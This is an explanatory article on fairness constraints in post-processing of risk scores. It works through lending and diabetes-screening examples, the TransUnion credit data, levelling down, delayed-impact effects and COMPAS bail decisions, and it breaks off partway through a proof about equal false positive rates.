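# Fairness and accuracy in adjusting biased scores: when debiasing must cost accuracy and when it need not

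## Scores, thresholds and what a fairness constraint costs

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers often use scores to help make decisions about people. A score ranks people by their predicted chance of an outcome, such as loan default, re-arrest or disease. A statistical model computes the score from past records, and a cut-off turns it into a decision. The results often differ between social groups. One group may get fewer loans, or more of its members may be jailed before trial even though they would not have committed a crime if released. Debiasing means trying to reduce such differences. Post-processing is the kind of debiasing that interferes least with existing systems. It leaves the finished model unchanged and adjusts only its scores, cut-offs or decisions until the results meet a chosen fairness criterion.

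Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a change must make the decisions worse. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) describe a decade of research that came to treat lost accuracy as an inherent consequence of fairness. A short, valid proof supports that view, but it relies on assumptions about the score, the data and the purpose of the decision that real cases meet to very different degrees.

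### From a score to a decision

The Bayes-optimal score gives each person r(x), the true probability that the outcome occurs for someone with recorded characteristics x. No score built on the same information predicts better, but even this score leaves plenty of uncertainty, since two people with identical records receive the same number even if one repays a loan and the other defaults.

The best use of such a score follows from costs and benefits. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, work it out for diabetes screening. Testing a patient who has diabetes brings a net benefit v(1). Testing a patient who does not have it brings v(0), a negative number, because the test costs time, money and discomfort. For a patient with risk r(x), the expected gain from testing is

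r(x) · v(1) + (1 − r(x)) · v(0),

which is above zero exactly when

r(x) > −v(0) / (v(1) − v(0)).

The right-hand side is the threshold. In the screening case, it reduces to the cost of a test divided by the benefit of early treatment, so if early treatment is worth 50 times what the test costs, doctors should test everyone with a risk above 2%. The rule's utility, its total value to the decision maker, is the sum of the expected gains over all patients. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is the special case of utility in which all errors count the same, which makes the threshold 1/2.

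The formula for the threshold does not include group membership. Group membership may well help to estimate r(x), but once that estimate is right, the same threshold is best for everyone. Suppose a lender approves someone in one group with a 0.6 chance of repaying and rejects someone in another group with a 0.7 chance. Swapping the two keeps the number of loans the same and adds 0.1 expected repayments. Any rule that departs from a single threshold can be improved by a swap of this sort. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove this formally in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, and add that a single threshold is also fair in one sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

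### Base rates, calibration and three fairness criteria

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, which equals the average of the group's Bayes-optimal scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier paper also titled *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that groups with different base rates must have different distributions of true risk, whichever characteristics the model uses.

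A score is calibrated if, among people in each group with the same score, the outcome occurs at a rate equal to that score. For example, among applicants with a repayment score of 0.8, 80% of those in each group should repay. The true probabilities are always calibrated, but so are some very crude scores, such as one that gives every member of a group the group's base rate.

Unlike calibration, which applies to scores, the usual fairness criteria apply to decisions about whom to select. Three of these criteria recur throughout the literature. "Selecting" a person can mean granting a loan, offering a test or ordering detention.

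- Demographic parity: the decision maker selects each group at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: among people with the positive outcome (those who would repay, say), the decision maker selects each group at the same rate. This rate is the true positive rate.
- Equalised odds: true positive rates are equal across groups, and so are false positive rates, the rates of selection among people without the positive outcome.

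Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they found demographic parity inadequate. When base rates differ, even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay, violates demographic parity. A lender can also satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. When prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score generally cannot also give equal error rates to groups with different base rates.

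The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a score's true positive rate, on the vertical axis, against its false positive rate, on the horizontal axis, at every possible threshold. A strict threshold selects almost nobody, so its point is near the bottom left corner, and loosening the threshold moves the point up and to the right. The better a score separates people who will repay from those who will not, the higher the curve rises above the diagonal, which represents random guessing. When each group has its own curve, equal opportunity requires the two groups' points to be at the same height, and equalised odds requires them to be the same point.

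### Three places to intervene

Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by penalising the model for unequal results. Post-processing adjusts the finished model's outputs.

Hardt and colleagues designed the standard post-processing method. For each group, the decision maker needs the joint distribution of score and outcome in past data. Equal opportunity then requires only a separate threshold for each group, chosen so that both groups have the same true positive rate. Equalised odds is harder because the two groups' ROC curves may not cross at a useful point. The method handles this by setting two thresholds within the same group. It rejects everyone below the lower one, accepts everyone above the upper one, and decides by lottery for those in between. Each decision uses only the person's score and group.

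In principle, building fairness into a model from the start does no better than adjusting an optimal score afterwards. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfying equalised odds or equal opportunity can always be derived from the Bayes-optimal score and group membership, because the rest of a person's record carries no further information about the outcome. In-processing, which applies the fairness constraint during training, can achieve the same result. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) does this by training a classifier with penalties for errors that vary from person to person, which has the same effect as moving the threshold.

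Full equality is rarely the only option, so a decision maker may want to know how much utility partial equality sacrifices. The trade-off frontier is the set of decision rules for which neither fairness nor utility can improve without a loss in the other. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a group-specific threshold to the true probability. The frontier's position depends on the population, the utilities and the fairness measure, not on the choice between pre-, in- and post-processing. With some fairness measures that count how a decision affects the people concerned, the frontier can include rules that select people below a threshold in preference to those above it.

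### Why a constraint cannot improve on the best rule

A fairness constraint cannot raise the highest utility that a decision rule can achieve, because it only removes rules from consideration. The best rule that satisfies the constraint was also available without it, so its utility cannot exceed that of the best rule overall. The two utilities are equal if the best rule overall already satisfies the constraint.

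That coincidence is rare. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, in a measure-theoretic sense, no utility-maximising rule satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. A tiny change in the distributions is enough to break the equality. The fairness constraint then lowers accuracy by shifting the cut-off. As *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) sets out, the best unconstrained rule selects a person when r(x) is at least 1/2, and the best fair rule often adds an adjustment for the person's group to that cut-off. Everyone whose probability lies between the two cut-offs gets the decision that is more likely to be wrong.

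### A worked example

A lender has 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 50 people have a 0.8 probability of repaying and 50 have a 0.2 probability. In group B, 20 have a 0.8 probability and 80 have a 0.2 probability. The lender's scores equal these probabilities. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or rejects someone who would default.

Group A has 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50 people who would repay, a base rate of 50%. Group B has 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32, a base rate of 32%.

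With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves the 70 high scorers and rejects the 130 low scorers. Each decision has a 0.8 chance of being correct, so the lender can expect 160 correct decisions out of 200, an accuracy of 80%. Rejecting a high scorer or approving a low scorer cuts the chance of a correct decision from 0.8 to 0.2, which lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6. The expected loss from a fairness criterion is therefore 0.6 correct decisions times the number of decisions it requires the lender to change.

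Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. The threshold of 0.5 approves 50 people in A and 20 in B, a gap of 30. The lender can narrow the gap by one person by rejecting a high scorer in A or approving a low scorer in B, and each such change loses 0.6 correct decisions on average. Closing the gap takes 30 changes, which reduces the number of correct decisions by 30 × 0.6 = 18, to 142 out of 200, or 71%.

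The lender can split those 30 departures between the groups in any way without changing the accuracy. A formula in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) explains why. For two groups of equal size, the best rule under demographic parity raises one group's cut-off from 1/2 to 1/2 + t and lowers the other's to 1/2 − t. In this example t is 0.3, so the cut-offs are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. These are exactly the scores of A's high scorers and B's low scorers, so the lender has to choose among them by lottery. Thirty extra rejections in A and thirty extra loans in B are very different policies for the applicants, but they give the same accuracy. They would differ in utility if the lender weighed the two kinds of error differently. For example, if bad loans cost enough to put the lender's best threshold at 0.6, approving a low scorer loses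 0.4 units of utility and rejecting a high scorer loses only 0.2, so the lender would make all 30 changes in group A.

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who would repay. In A, the threshold of 0.5 approves 40 of the 50, a true positive rate of 80%. In B it approves 16 of the 32, a rate of 50%. The lender has to close a gap of 30 percentage points, and the two ways of doing it no longer cost the same:

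- Approving low scorers in B works slowly, because only one in five would repay. Each approval adds 0.2 / 32 = 0.625 points to B's rate. Closing the gap takes 48 approvals, which cost 28.8 correct decisions and bring accuracy down to 65.6%.
- Rejecting high scorers in A works fast. Each rejection takes 0.8 / 50 = 1.6 points off A's rate. Closing the gap takes 30 / 1.6 = 18.75 rejections, which cost 11.25 correct decisions. That leaves 148.75 out of 200, or 74.4%.

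Mixtures of the two fall in between, so 74.4% is the highest accuracy available. The lender uses a lottery to reject an average of 18.75 of group A's 50 high scorers. Of those rejected, an average of 15 would have repaid. Nobody in group B gains a loan. The criterion requires equal rates, and lowering the better-off group's rate equalises them with the least loss of accuracy.

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which start at 20% in A (10 of the 50 who would default) and about 6% in B (4 of 68). Simple thresholds can equalise both the true and false positive rates only by approving everyone or no one. If the lender uses lotteries, the best rates it can give both groups are a true positive rate of 54% and a false positive rate of 13.5%. To reach them, it rejects about 16.2 high scorers in A and approves about 6.5 low scorers in B, for an accuracy of 73.2%.

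| Criterion | Approved in A | Approved in B | Departures | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 high | 20 high | 0 | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 31.25 high | 20 high | 18.75 | 74.4% |
| Equalised odds | 33.8 high | 20 high, 6.5 low | 22.7 | 73.2% |
| Demographic parity (one of many ways) | 50 high | 20 high, 30 low | 30 | 71% |

The frontier between the top and bottom rows is a straight line. Narrowing the gap in approval rates by one percentage point lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, so a lender who tolerates a 10-point gap gets 74% accuracy.

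The size of these losses depends on how closely the outcome and group membership are related. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) measure this as the alignment between the probability of the outcome and the probability of belonging to a group. In the example, 50 of the 70 high scorers belong to A, so favouring high scorers also favours A. If each group had contained 35 high scorers, none of the three criteria would have caused a loss.

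### What the argument assumes

The proof compares the best fair rule with the best rule overall, using the same correct measure for both. In practice, a decision maker compares the fair rule with the rule currently in use and evaluates both on the available data. Applying the proof to this practical comparison requires three assumptions.

Accuracy has to be measured against the right labels. A recorded label is the outcome as it stands in the data, which may differ from the true target, the outcome the decision maker cares about. If they differ, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a loss of agreement with faulty records. *ABCFair* (2024) tested this on a dataset of school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each pupil. Several debiasing methods trained on the biased labels showed the familiar trade-off when judged by those labels. When the unbiased labels were used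 instead, accuracy rose as fairness rose, and the methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves a related result: there always exist "ideal" distributions on which one classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even if that classifier shows a trade-off on the given data. The theorem is weaker support than it may seem, because it doesn't show that such a distribution resembles the world in which the decisions take effect.

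The argument that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy assumes that the starting score is optimal. If it is not, a fairness adjustment may happen to move the decision rule closer to the best one. Smith and colleagues studied an example in property taxes, which US counties base on estimates of each home's value. Current estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. Fairness here means that tax rises in proportion to a home's value. The models behind these estimates are well below the trade-off frontier, so accuracy and fairness can improve together. Smith and colleagues used data on 26 million sales to simulate what would happen if assessors used more information about each property. Accuracy improved in most cases, and in more than 99% of those, fairness improved too. These gains came from better data rather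 than post-processing, but they show how much both can improve when the starting score is inferior.

If a score is close to the Bayes-optimal score, the best fair rule built on it is close to the best possible fair rule. Hardt and colleagues bound the difference in expected loss for equalised odds and equal opportunity. Let d be the largest difference, over all groups, outcomes and cut-offs, between the share of people the imperfect score places above a cut-off and the share the Bayes-optimal score places above it. Then the best fair rule built on the imperfect score has an expected loss at most 2√2 · d above that of the best possible fair rule.

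The case for a single threshold depends on the utility function. Its derivation assumes that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it, and that each decision is independent of the others. Corbett-Davies and Goel list cases where these assumptions fail. Detaining a person from one group may do more social harm than detaining a person from another. A lender may have too little capital for all its good borrowers, and then someone has to decide whose welfare comes first. A diverse student body may benefit every student in it. In such cases, group-specific thresholds can maximise utility when it includes everything the decision maker values, even if they reduce a narrower measure such as profit or accuracy.

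### Four meanings of a "biased score"

People who call a score biased may be describing four different conditions, and the argument applies with full force to only one of them.

A score's average may differ between groups because their base rates differ. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues give the example of diabetes in the United States, which affects 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans. Medical researchers have suggested testing everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, which means testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To test 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. This would hurt members of both groups, because some Asian patients at real risk would go without a test and some White patients would have one that is not worth its cost. Nothing is wrong with the score, so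 the adjustment can only reduce utility.

A score may also be miscalibrated for one group. The diabetes score has this problem if the model leaves out race, because Asian patients have more diabetes than White patients of the same age and weight for height. A nominal cut-off of 1.5% then corresponds to a true risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, is similarly miscalibrated by sex. In Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, against about 65% of men with the same score. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that using a miscalibrated score amounts to applying the wrong cut-off to a group. If so, setting different cut-offs on the faulty score can restore a single cut-off on true risk, and the adjustment raises utility. But the decision maker has to take race or sex into account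 openly, which the law sometimes forbids and which may reduce public trust.

Sometimes the score is calibrated for both groups but less informative for one of them. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues construct a case in which 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. The score assigns Black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but assigns every white defendant 20%. A judge who detains everyone above 30% then detains some Black defendants and no white ones, even though the score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for both groups. Redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, worked similarly, except that the lenders ignored information about the group they wanted to turn away. A lender can move the cut-off to approve more people from a poorly measured group, but needs better data to tell which of them will repay. Under equalised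 odds, the group with the worst predictions limits how well the whole system can perform. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit, because it gives the decision maker a reason to collect that data.

Finally, the score may predict the wrong label. Police arrest Black and white Americans at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that a Black defendant will offend. Standard checks such as calibration and false positive rates miss this error because they treat the recorded label as the truth. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers often concede the labels may be biased but rarely measure by how much. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, since arrests and convictions are usually the only outcomes observed. Practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because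 they believe those records are closer to the offences people actually commit.

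## Credit scores: what each fairness criterion costs a lender

When Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, they tested both on American credit scores and calculated how much profit a lender would give up under each. The data come from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which a 2003 law on credit reporting required. They include 301,536 scores from the credit bureau TransUnion for 2003, ranging from 300 for the riskiest borrowers to 850 for the safest. Hardt and colleagues compared four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white (non-Hispanic).

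The outcome is default, which here means falling at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. Everyone else counts as a repayer. This broad definition overstates a lender's risk on a new loan. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broad definition because it brings out the difference between their two criteria. Their profit figures are useful for comparing the criteria, but a real lender's losses could be quite different.

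The imaginary lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. It helps to put this in units: a repaid loan earns 18 and a default loses 82, so a loan to someone with probability p of repaying has an expected profit of

18p − 82(1 − p) = 100p − 82.

At a 90% chance of repayment the lender expects to gain 8. At 60% it expects to lose 22.

### Five lending rules

| Lending rule | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
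|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None: each group's cut-off is the score at which 82% of that group repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everyone, at 620 | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate among repayers in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Same approval rate among repayers, and the same among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same approval rate among all applicants | 69.8% |

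The race-blind rule earns slightly less profit because borrowers with the same score repay at slightly different rates in different groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, analysed the white and Black borrowers in these data using a break-even repayment rate of about 83%. The most profitable cut-off was around 600 for white borrowers and around 655 for Black borrowers, who repaid less often at a given score. A lender with a single cut-off between the two rejects some white applicants who would be profitable and approves some Black applicants who lose it money. These applicants are all close to break-even, so each mistake costs little. Under the race-blind rule, Black borrowers who would repay are still much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian borrowers who would repay, because more of them score below 620.

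Demographic parity is expensive because the groups' scores are distributed so differently. To approve the same share of every group, the lender has to set the cut-off far below break-even for some groups and far above it for others. In the worked example with 200 applicants, every changed decision cost the same. Here the cost per decision rises as the cut-off moves away from break-even. The first extra borrowers are almost worth lending to, but a loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying loses 22 on average. Demographic parity also overshoots equal opportunity, because Black applicants who would repay become more likely to get loans than other applicants who would repay.

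Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity. It requires equal approval rates only among people who repay, so it allows gaps in overall approval rates that come from different base rates. The cut-offs move in the same direction as under demographic parity, but less far. Equalised odds also requires equal approval rates among defaulters. This raises the cost to 19.8% because the score predicts repayment better for some groups than for others, as the ROC curves show.

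### How post-processing finds the best cut-offs

The lender draws an ROC curve for each group from the distribution of scores and the repayment rate at each score. The curve plots the share of repayers approved (the true positive rate, TPR) against the share of defaulters approved (the false positive rate, FPR).

If a share b of the group repays, the profit per applicant is

18 · b · TPR − 82 · (1 − b) · FPR.

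Points with equal profit lie on a straight line with slope 82(1 − b) / 18b, and lines further up and to the left represent more profit. Without a fairness constraint, the most profitable cut-off is where the highest of these lines that still reaches the ROC curve touches it. The slope is about 1.1 for a group in which 80% repay (b = 0.8) and about 4.6 for a group in which 50% repay (b = 0.5). A steeper line touches the curve further down, where the lender approves fewer people. So even if two groups had identical ROC curves, a smaller share of repayers would get loans in the group with the lower base rate.

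Under equal opportunity, the lender has to find the best height for all the groups' points to share. Moving a group away from its most profitable point costs money, and Hardt and colleagues show that this cost is a convex function of the height, so it falls to a single minimum and then rises. The total over all groups has the same shape. The lender can therefore find the best height by ternary search, which tries two heights, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats until the remaining range is small. Each group ends up with one fixed cut-off, so no applicant is accepted or rejected at random.

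Under equalised odds, the groups' ROC curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. The lender can take four steps to find a better shared point and the lottery that reaches it.

1. For each group, the lender finds every combination of error rates that it could reach by choosing at random between cut-offs. Mixing two cut-offs gives any point on the straight line between them, so the reachable area is the convex hull of the ROC curve, the smallest shape without dents that contains it.
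2. The lender overlaps the hulls. A point in the overlap is reachable in every group.
3. The best point for any lender is somewhere on the upper-left edge of the overlap, and the balance between profits and losses determines where.
4. In each group, the lender uses one cut-off if the chosen point is on that group's curve, and a lottery between two cut-offs if the point is below it.

To illustrate the lottery with invented numbers, suppose that a cut-off of 620 in group B approves 15% of defaulters and 68% of repayers. The score predicts better in group A, where the lender could approve 80% of repayers for the same 15% of defaulters. Under equalised odds, it must lower that 80% to 68% to match group B. In group A, a cut-off of 700 approves 5% of defaulters and 60% of repayers, and a cut-off of 500 approves 45% and 92%. If the lender applies the 700 cut-off to a random three-quarters of A's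 applicants and the 500 cut-off to the rest, it approves 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 45 = 15% of defaulters and 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 92 = 68% of repayers. Everyone in A above 700 then gets a loan, nobody below 500 does, and those in between have a one-in-four chance.

The lottery deliberately discards information about group A. At any false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is that of the group with the lowest curve, so the worst-predicted group sets the limit. In the credit data, the score was most accurate for white borrowers, who are the majority. A lender bound only by equal opportunity can use its better information about white applicants to turn away more of the defaulters among them. Equalised odds rules this out, since white defaulters would then find it harder to borrow than minority defaulters. It also makes the lender more cautious overall, so repayers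 in every group are slightly less likely to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

### Why the score and the group are enough

When the score is Bayes-optimal, a lender loses nothing by ignoring the rest of an applicant's file. Hardt and colleagues prove this for any fairness criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of groups, outcomes and decisions, which includes demographic parity and their own two criteria.

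Any fair rule that uses an applicant's full file can be replaced by an equally fair and profitable rule that uses only their group and their score, which here is their true probability of repaying. The new rule picks at random the file of someone with the same group and score, applies the old rule to that file, and gives the applicant the result. Among people with the same group and score, the rest of the file doesn't help predict who will repay, so the swap leaves every approval rate and error rate unchanged. Since this holds for any fair rule, including the best one, a lender can do as well as the best fair rule using only group and score.

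For a score that is only nearly Bayes-optimal, the extra loss is at most 2√2 · d if no single error adds more than 1 to the loss. At any cut-off, each of a group's two error rates can be off by at most d, so by Pythagoras a point on the ROC curve moves by at most √2 · d. The two groups' points may move in different directions, but some point that both groups can reach is always within 2d of the ideal one. The expected loss changes by at most √2 for each unit of distance, so it rises by at most 2√2 · d. With d = 0.02, the extra loss is at most about 0.057.

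This guarantee compares the adjusted rule with the best fair rule, so it does not limit how much a lender can lose by requiring fairness. If the score is uninformative, the best fair rule built on it may be poor. Hardt and colleagues advise decision makers to look for better data first and to adjust the score only when that is no longer possible.

Hardt and colleagues also use two imaginary populations to show a limit on what can be learned from such statistics. In the first, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is poorer. The best score is a person's wealth, which violates equalised odds, so the correction gives extra points to the poorer group. In the second, the lender has a measure of financial history that satisfies equalised odds on its own, but it can predict better by adding points for belonging to one group, or for a proxy such as the language spoken at home. The correction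 takes those points away. They choose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both populations. A lender that gives up 20% of its profit to satisfy equalised odds therefore cannot tell from error rates whether it is ending a form of racial profiling or compensating for unequal wealth.

### Levelling down

In the worked example, the cheapest way to reach equal opportunity was to lower group A's approval rate without giving group B any more loans. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and argues that it is common. The term comes from moral philosophy, where critics use it to object to the view that equality is good in itself, even when it benefits nobody.

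Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designers can flag more Black patients for follow-up, accepting some false alarms to catch more cancers. At some point, flagging more patients lowers accuracy too much. If a gap remains, the designers can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

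Fairness software tends to do this because it looks for the most accurate rule that satisfies parity. Reversing decisions close to the cut-off loses the least accuracy, and every group has some of these. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group's rate would mean reversing decisions in which the model has more confidence. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on census records under three different criteria. Each time, the better-off group's rate fell while the other group's rose. Developers can easily overlook this, since standard reports give only the gap between the groups. The results can be worse in image recognition, where work by Zietlow and others, cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, found that most methods narrowed the gap by lowering every group's true positive rate.

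The credit rules can also deny loans to white applicants who would have repaid, which does nothing for Black applicants unless the lender is short of capital and lends them the money instead. Hardt and colleagues accept this drawback because the rules push lenders to collect better data. A lender that only maximises profit may find a small group not worth studying. If the score cannot identify the good borrowers in that group, they go without loans and can do nothing about it. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve them at the same rate as repayers in other groups. Because the lender cannot tell them apart from defaulters, it has to lend to many defaulters too, and it loses money until it finds better data. Equalised odds gives a stronger incentive, since even a small group can then cost the lender a lot.

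Mittelstadt and colleagues consider a similar defence, in which a developer deliberately lowers a model's performance for the better-off group so that the company loses business until the model works acceptably for everyone. They accept that this might sometimes be justified, but most levelling down in machine learning is an unintended side effect, and making a model worse does not by itself lead anyone to improve it. In lending, the incentive argument also leaves out the harm to applicants who would have repaid but are now turned away. The lender loses profit, but these applicants lose their loans, and they have no more power to improve the score than the badly predicted group had.

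As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a certain approval rate or true positive rate. Lowering another group's rate does not count towards this goal. On the census data, they raised the rate of positive decisions for women to match the rate for men and left decisions about men unchanged. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. They then raised the women's rate only as far as ordinary demographic parity would have, again leaving decisions about men unchanged. This reduced accuracy less than ordinary demographic parity did. The additional loss under ordinary parity came from worse decisions about men, which narrowed the gap but did not raise the women's rate any further.

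### What happens to borrowers afterwards

The profit figures cover a single round of lending and leave out what the loans do to the people who receive them. A team that included Hardt took up this question in Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. The expected change for someone with probability p of repaying is

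75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to lose 15 points by getting the loan.

Lenders that maximise profit are usually stricter than this. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender wants at least an 80% chance of repayment, and if it costs ten times as much, about 91%. People whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and the lender's cut-off would benefit on average from loans they cannot get. If a fairness criterion lowers the cut-off for a disadvantaged group, these people are the first to get loans, and the group's average score rises. If the cut-off keeps falling, the lender also lends to people whom a loan will probably hurt, and eventually the group's average score ends up lower than if it had received no loans.

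Liu and colleagues applied the model to the Black and white borrowers in the TransUnion data. When the loss from a default was four times the profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and had about the same effect on their average score as maximizing profit. When the loss was ten times the profit, neither criterion lowered their average score.

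Equal opportunity is not always the safer criterion. Liu and colleagues found that in some populations it lowers the disadvantaged group's average score while demographic parity raises it. Equal opportunity can also lead a lender to approve fewer people from that group than it would if it only maximised profit. This happens when the group has a lower approval rate overall but a higher one among its repayers, so equalising the rates for repayers lowers the group's approval rate. If the lender underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, it starts out making that group too few loans, and a fairness criterion is less likely to make it lend too much.

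Liu and colleagues suggest targeting the outcome directly. The lender decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then chooses the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit. This avoids loans that are likely to do harm, but the lender needs a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers. Some borrowers can also be harmed even when the group's average rises, because each one who defaults loses 150 points.

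Later effects can also change the cost to the lender. Valdrighi and colleagues looked at a second round of lending, after the first had changed people's scores. Lending to an applicant just below break-even costs almost nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan to them is profitable. If they default, their score falls and the lender can refuse them next time. A slightly lower cut-off therefore increases the lender's profit in the second round.

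The extent of this depends on how fairness is defined. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants and compared a rule that equalises the two groups' rejection rates with one that lowers the rejection rate of the worse-off group. Both rules reduced the cut-off for Black applicants. The equalising rule also raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700, so many of them lost the chance to improve their scores. White borrowers make up 88% of the data, and under this rule the lender's second-round result was best with no weight on fairness. The other rule left the white cut-off almost unchanged, and fairness and profit improved together up to a point. With the score gains and losses that Liu and colleagues used, a lender whose cut-off for Black applicants was anywhere between 655 and about 580 would have treated them more fairly, and done at least as well in the second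 round, with a lower one.

These results cover only the second round. Lending to applicants near break-even loses very little in the first round, so lowering the cut-off slightly should pay off overall, but lowering it to 580 means making many loans that lose money at first. The simulation also lowers every rejected applicant's score by 50 points, but the advantage of a slightly lower cut-off does not depend on this.

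The choice of measure can mislead here too. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case where repayment doesn't raise a borrower's score but default still lowers it by 150 points, so loans can only do harm. Looser lending made the lender's second-round decisions more accurate. This was because more Black borrowers had defaulted and become less likely to repay, which made it correct to reject them. When the researchers measured the lender's profit instead, the improvement disappeared.

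## Bail decisions in Broward County: fairness constraints and public safety

A fairness constraint reduces a lender's profit, but in pretrial detention it may lead a court to release people who go on to commit violent crimes and to jail others who would have done no harm. Well-known estimates of these effects come from Broward County, Florida, where courts use COMPAS scores in pretrial decisions.

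COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand Broward County defendants with their arrests over the next two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of black defendants with no new arrest had scored 5 or higher, against 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored 4 or lower. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this. Of the defendants who scored 5 or higher, 63% of black people and 59% of white people had a new arrest. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also defended the score,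 arguing that it was calibrated for each race. ProPublica answered that the errors still fell unequally on the two groups.

### The best rule under each constraint

In their 2017 study, Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked how much public safety a court would lose by removing such disparities. "Selecting" a person here means detaining them, so a false positive is a detained person who would not have committed a violent crime. Let d(X) be the probability that a rule detains someone with recorded characteristics X. Let Y be 1 if that person would commit a violent crime when released, and 0 if not. The utility of the rule is

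u(d, c) = E[Y · d(X)] − c · E[d(X)],

where E is the average over all defendants. The first term measures the violent crime that the rule prevents, and the second charges a cost c for each person detained. If c is 0.25, preventing one violent crime is worth detaining four people. With p(X) as the true probability of a violent crime, the formula becomes

u(d, c) = E[d(X) · (p(X) − c)],

so detaining someone adds to utility exactly when their risk is above c. The formula treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally costly, although jailing the only carer of young children arguably does more harm than jailing someone without children.

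Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved what the best rule looks like with no constraint and under three different ones. They assume that risk varies continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1. Exactly one rule is then best in each case:

- With no constraint, the court detains everyone whose risk is at least c.
- Under demographic parity, the court uses a separate threshold for each group.
- Under equal false positive rates, it also uses a separate threshold for each group, generally at different levels from those for demographic parity.
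- Under demographic parity among defendants with similar records, it uses a separate threshold for each combination of group and record.

For example, a court might detain white defendants whose risk is above 10% but black defendants only if their risk is above 20%. Unlike the lender with 200 applicants, the court doesn't need lotteries, because no large group of people has exactly the same risk.

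The proof for demographic parity is short. The court has to detain the same share of each group, and it prevents the most crime by choosing the riskiest people in each. Equal false positive rates are harder, because swapping one detainee for another can change the false positive rate. The proof starts from a rule that equalises the rates without using a threshold in every group, and builds a better one. Some invented numbers show how:

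1. In at least one group, the rule must detain some people while releasing others who are riskier. Suppose it detains ten people with a 10% risk and releases many with a 40% risk.
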